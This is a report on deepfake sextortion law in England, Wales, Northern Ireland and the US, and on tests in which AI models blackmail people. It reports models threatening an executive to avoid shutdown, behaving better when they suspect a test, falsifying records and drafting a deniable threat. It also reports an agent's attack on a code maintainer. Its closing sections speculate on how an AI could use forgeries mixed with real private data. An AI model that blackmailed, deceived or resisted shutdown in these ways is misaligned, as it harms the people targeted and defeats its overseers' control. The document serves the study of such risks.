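In England and Wales, threatening to release a fake image unless someone pays is blackmail, because an "unwarranted demand with menaces" doesn't have to involve a threat to reveal something true. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes he has reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to enforce it. A person who forged the image would struggle to claim he believed either.

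But the gain or loss has to be in money or other property, so the offense may not cover someone who makes threats to get sex or to keep a politician quiet.

Another offense fills part of this gap. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended, threatening to share an intimate image of someone is a crime whether or not the person making the threat wants money. According to *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*, this clearly includes deepfakes that appear to show a real, identifiable person. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists, so the law can also apply to people who only pretend to have one. The victim doesn't have to prove whether the image is real or fake before the police can act.

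According to the article, the remaining gap is in the duties of online platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to remove it when it appears. But sextortion puts pressure on the target as soon as the threat arrives, when there may be nothing on any regulated platform to remove. The threat may come in a private message and may involve posting the image on a site outside Britain. The article proposes a duty on app stores, search engines and payment companies to stop providing and promoting tools made mainly for sexual deepfakes. It also proposes that the regulator consider threats as well as published images.

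The article also lists blackmail among the legal categories it says are built around a real act or a genuine recording. This seems overstated for England and Wales, where the blackmail offense applies well to threats that use a false image to demand money. Finding the offender is often harder than finding an offense that applies. Police in Northern Ireland investigated the fake video of the politician Cara Hunter, but three years later they had still not identified who made it. The article adds that the authorities tell some victims nothing can be done about a sender who hides behind an anonymous account or encrypted messages.

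Northern Ireland's justice department has proposed new offenses for creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes of adults. Prosecutors would have to prove that the offender wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause humiliation, alarm or distress. The region's human rights commission objects that motives are often mixed or hard to prove, and recommends a basic offense that applies whatever the motive.

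None of these intimate-image laws would help the principal, whose recording is about a bribe. She would have to rely on the law of blackmail.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish or threaten to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI forgeries. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make a reasonable effort to remove identical copies, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. Victims can report a platform that misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. Critics worry that people will use the removal system to suppress lawful speech.

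The criminal part of the Act applies as soon as someone makes a threat, but the removal part can only help after publication. In the model of when a target pays, fast removal reduces the harm from a release, so paying to prevent one is worth less. Removal would help most against a threat to post an image publicly and would do little against a threat to send it directly to the target's mother, because she may see it within minutes. The rule about identical copies is also less useful against a forger, who can produce a slightly different image each time.

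In September 2026, a court sentenced James Strahler, an Ohio man and the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. Some of his crimes were sextortion in the strict sense. Daily Citizen's *Feds Convict First Person for Crimes Under ‘Take It Down’ Act* quotes prosecutors as saying he demanded nude photos from the mothers of his adult victims and threatened to circulate explicit images he had created of their daughters.

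The length of the sentence is little guide to the penalty for a threat alone, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Local police first charged him with misdemeanors, but he kept harassing his victims after his release, and federal agents arrested him only after more women had come forward.

By July 2026, federal prosecutors had won three cases involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarizes a report by the legal news site Court Watch. All three offenders had targeted several women. Court Watch doubts that the Act will work as well in isolated cases, such as when an ex-boyfriend or classmate makes fakes of one person.

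An offender with many victims leaves more evidence and gives prosecutors a stronger reason to spend time on him. Police were first led to Strahler by a woman's report. She and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Someone who receives a single message from an anonymous account abroad can give the police much less evidence.

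## Tests of AI systems that blackmail, and what forgery would add

In simulations, AI systems have threatened to expose people without being told to. They usually demand obedience instead of money, typically that someone cancel their shutdown. In the best-known experiment, the secret they threatened to reveal was true.

### The 2025 experiment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published this experiment in June 2025. Its researchers put 16 language models from several companies to work, one at a time, on a fictional company's email. *Anthropic Made LLMs Choose Between Failing and Misbehaving and They Blackmailed Executives* explains that each model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model then found emails showing that the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an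 affair.

heise online's *Study* quotes one of the resulting threats. The model told the executive that everyone concerned, up to the board of directors, would receive detailed documentation of his affair if he went ahead. If he canceled the deletion planned for 5 p.m., the information would "remain confidential". Like a human blackmailer, the model made both a threat and a promise.

Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The models often recognized that this was wrong. According to gentic.news, Grok wrote in its reasoning that the plan was "risky and unethical" but perhaps the most effective one available.

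No model had to forge anything, because within the story the affair was real and the evidence was in the company's own messages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes sample reasoning in which a model notes that it has emails that could destroy the executive's marriage. His wife would probably believe them, since the company's server and the other woman would both have copies. The experiment therefore shows that many models would use a damaging secret they came across, but not whether they would invent one.

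### How newer models behave

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored perfectly on this test, meaning none blackmailed anyone.

Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier models blackmailed because of a gap in their training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as email. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from enormous amounts of text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

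Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well, with a small fraction of the data. Those conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the model probably learned more than how to pass them.

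Other companies' models vary widely. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tried the blackmail scenario on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs for each set of instructions. The right-hand column of the table shows the results when the instructions also told the model not to jeopardize human safety.

| Model | Blackmail rate, standard instructions | Blackmail rate, added safety instruction |
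|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, still blackmailed in 95 percent of runs with the standard instructions. DeepSeek's rate rose from 72 to 99 percent over four versions. The behavior therefore doesn't disappear as models become more capable, and it seems to depend on what each developer trains for. These rates may not apply to later versions of the companies' models.

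Telling a model that a compliance team would review its actions had less effect than the safety instruction. GPT-4.1 still blackmailed in 71 percent of runs, and DeepSeek V3.2's rate didn't change.

A score of zero can also reflect incompetence. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never blackmailed anyone, apparently because it couldn't carry out the plan coherently. In a different scenario, it leaked confidential documents in 49 percent of runs.

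Later training can also make a model worse. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, to follow a written set of rules, including rules to be honest and avoid harm. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one version of the experiment, it earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. In the other, it could earn them by cheating on coding tasks.

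Neither the math nor the coding rewards involved blackmail. But on the evaluation that came out of Anthropic's 2025 study, every model took harmful actions more often after the math training and slightly more often after the coding training. The rules had not helped on this evaluation even before the models were rewarded for breaking them. At that point, two of the three rule-trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model.

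After the math training, 92 percent of the rule-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that their rules did not apply, in one case because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". Khursheed and colleagues tested only one small model and used deliberately artificial rewards. But their results suggest that a developer who has trained a model not to blackmail should test it again after training it for something else.

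### Whether the tests predict real behavior

An obvious objection is that the 2025 scenario was contrived. Fortune points out that it left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail. A real office assistant could complain to a manager or carry on working, and it would rarely learn of an affair and its own replacement on the same afternoon. The 96 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such an assistant would blackmail someone.

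In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report published with that model in 2025, Anthropic answers that it designed the scenarios to stress-test its models and had never seen Claude do anything comparable in the real world. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment, since a developer would want to discover such behavior before a real case occurs. In making it, Anthropic also concedes that the rates are not forecasts.

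In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun did something similar outside a laboratory. It had submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the tool's maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh says the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, in an account that appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

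The agent published first, like the people who sent fake pictures of the Russian borrower, so this was not quite an exposure threat. Shambaugh describes the agent as acting autonomously, but nobody knew who owned it, so it is hard to rule out that a person told it to write the article.

A more serious objection is that models may behave well because they recognize a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs it thought were real and 6.5 percent of those it thought were tests, according to gentic.news. Those two rates can't average to 96 percent, so they must come from a separate set of runs from the one behind that figure. They also don't prove that believing it was in a test caused Claude's restraint. Claude judged for itself whether each run was a test, and whatever made it suspicious in some runs may also have made it more cautious.

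The same doubt applies to the newer models' perfect scores. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the scenario a test or a manipulation and refused in all 100 runs. The run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic declined to report full results for that model on this group of tests, according to its system card, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Haiku had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior to be representative. Kutasov and colleagues report that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had also been trained on scenarios much like the test.

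Researchers can partly get around this by changing the model's internal state. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 percent, still far below the rates of the worst models. Anthropic similarly found that even its most severe suppression did not make Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Recognizing the test therefore seems to explain only some of this model's improvement. The method may miss some of the ways a model represents its suspicion, so 7 percent could be an underestimate.

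### Whether any model has forged compromising material

No published test appears to show an AI system fabricating compromising material and threatening someone with it. Several tests come close.

Anthropic expanded its tests in 2025 to see whether models would sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and models from several other companies consistently behaved unethically in these tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 prompts. Framing someone involves a false accusation, which becomes an exposure threat only if the model offers to withhold it in return for something.

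Other models have forged records to hide something. In a simulated security job described by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes and falsely said a colleague had approved them. In another simulation, a startup founder had made a suspicious payment to himself. In all 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 altered company records in ways that could conceal the payment, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so these counts don't rank the models fairly. The results do show that some models will falsify a document when it helps them finish a task.

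*From 8B to Frontier* reports one run in which Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, posed as another employee when it threatened the executive. It named his wife and only hinted at the affair, which was real.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped a person prepare a threat in one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations. A board member wanted material on a colleague whose vote she needed. The model searched her files and found a confidential personnel note about the colleague's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. It then drafted a veiled warning and told her the message was "entirely deniable". The model was acting as an assistant, and the note was genuine.

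The agent in the 2025 scenario worked through email, so it couldn't have produced a fake photograph. It could have made up a written accusation, but it didn't need to because a true one was available. Researchers could test for forgery by removing the emails that reveal the affair, giving the model an image generator and seeing whether it invents a scandal.

### Criminals who use AI agents for extortion

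In its threat intelligence report of August 2025, Anthropic describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to help set the ransom and wrote alarming ransom notes. Blackmailers usually have to guess how much a release would hurt the target, but in this case an AI agent helped estimate it. The material was genuine, as in the simulations, but a person, not the AI, chose to commit the crime.

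### What forgery would add

Nobody has tested an AI system that blackmails with forgeries, so the rest of this section is inference from the theory and the cases involving people.

PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh asking, after the matplotlib incident, what would happen if an agent sent someone's family a false accusation with an incriminating AI-generated picture. He warned that "living a life above reproach will not defend you".

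Forgery would give such a system more people to threaten. In the 2025 scenario, the model had leverage only because the executive was having an affair. A system that could fabricate evidence of an affair could also threaten a faithful executive, or everyone with the authority to cancel the shutdown.

But each additional target is another person who might report the system. Suppose each target independently has a 5 percent chance of telling the company. The system's chance of going unreported is then 95 percent with one target, 36 percent with 20, and below 1 percent with 100. Targets who compare their pictures will also realize that they all came from the same source, much as the politicians in Singapore who received similar extortion letters could compare theirs.

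More worryingly, the system could mix true private details with false images. An agent that handles someone's email may have access to messages showing which hotel he stayed in and who traveled with him. A fake that fits those facts will pass the checks that usually expose a forgery.

In the earlier example of the leaked archive, five correct details raised the school board's confidence that the archive was genuine from 18 to about 99 percent, because a forger would get most details wrong. If a forger with access to the real records gets as many right as a genuine archive would, correct details are no evidence either way, and the board's confidence should stay at 18 percent. A board that doesn't know the forger had this access will still raise its confidence to about 99 percent.

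Software can also easily keep up a threat for years. A human blackmailer risks arrest whenever he collects money, but an AI system that blackmails someone to stay in service has no money to collect.

A threat that never ends may be weaker than one with a deadline, because obeying it has a cost every month. Suppose that release would do the executive $60,000 worth of harm, and that obeying costs him $2,000 a month in extra work and risk to his job. If release were certain unless he obeyed, and obeying were sure to prevent it, obeying would be worthwhile for at most 30 months. If obeying lowers the chance of release by only 30 percentage points, it is worth at most $18,000, or nine months. An executive who expects the demands to last longer than that should refuse at once.

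He also has to believe the AI system's promise to stay quiet while he obeys. A system whose goal is to keep running has some reason to keep that promise, because publishing would use up its leverage. This resembles the continuing payments in Leppämäki's theory of blackmail. But one copy's promise need not bind another, and the company may be running several copies of the model and may replace them all next year.

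Carrying out the threat is also awkward for the system, because it has to publish before anyone turns it off, and publishing would confirm that turning it off was right. The reasoning of one model that Kutasov and colleagues retrained included the same point, that an AI that would blackmail people to avoid shutdown is exactly the kind that should be shut down.

### Real private data compared with forgeries

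Suppose the office's email agent holds real messages about the executive's affair and threatens to release them. He can't easily explain the problem to his employer without revealing the affair. Because other copies of the messages exist, he expects his wife to be, say, 95 percent sure that they are genuine. If the additional loss from the messages being believed is $100,000, residual harm is $10,000 and obedience lowers the chance of release by 30 percentage points, obedience is worth at most $31,500 to him.

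Now suppose he is innocent and the agent has only a fabricated picture, which his wife would think 10 percent likely to be genuine. He has nothing to confess, so he can report the threat this morning and ask the company to disconnect the agent. Suppose the chance of release is 20 percent if he obeys, 50 percent if he refuses but tells no one, and 25 percent if he reports the threat. The most that obeying is worth to him drops to $6,000 if his only alternative is to refuse and tell no one. It drops to $1,000 if he can report the threat, because obeying is only 5 percentage points safer than reporting.

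Reporting is especially effective against an agent that a company runs, because the company already knows which system to turn off. Reporting would have helped Shambaugh much less, because nobody knew who was running the agent that attacked him.

A guilty executive can also deny an affair more convincingly when the blackmailer is an AI system than when it is a human secretary. He can say that the system invented the affair to save itself, and everyone knows that it had the motive and the ability. Unlike a bare denial, this explains to his wife why the material exists. The lie could work for a recording that only the system holds, but it would probably fail for emails, because the other woman has copies in her own inbox.

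Forgery would therefore help an AI system most when it also has real private data, which it could use to make the fakes match known facts and to choose a person whom others already suspect. A company can't stop an outside system from making a fake picture out of its staff's public photographs, but it can decide how much of their private mail its own AI agents read.
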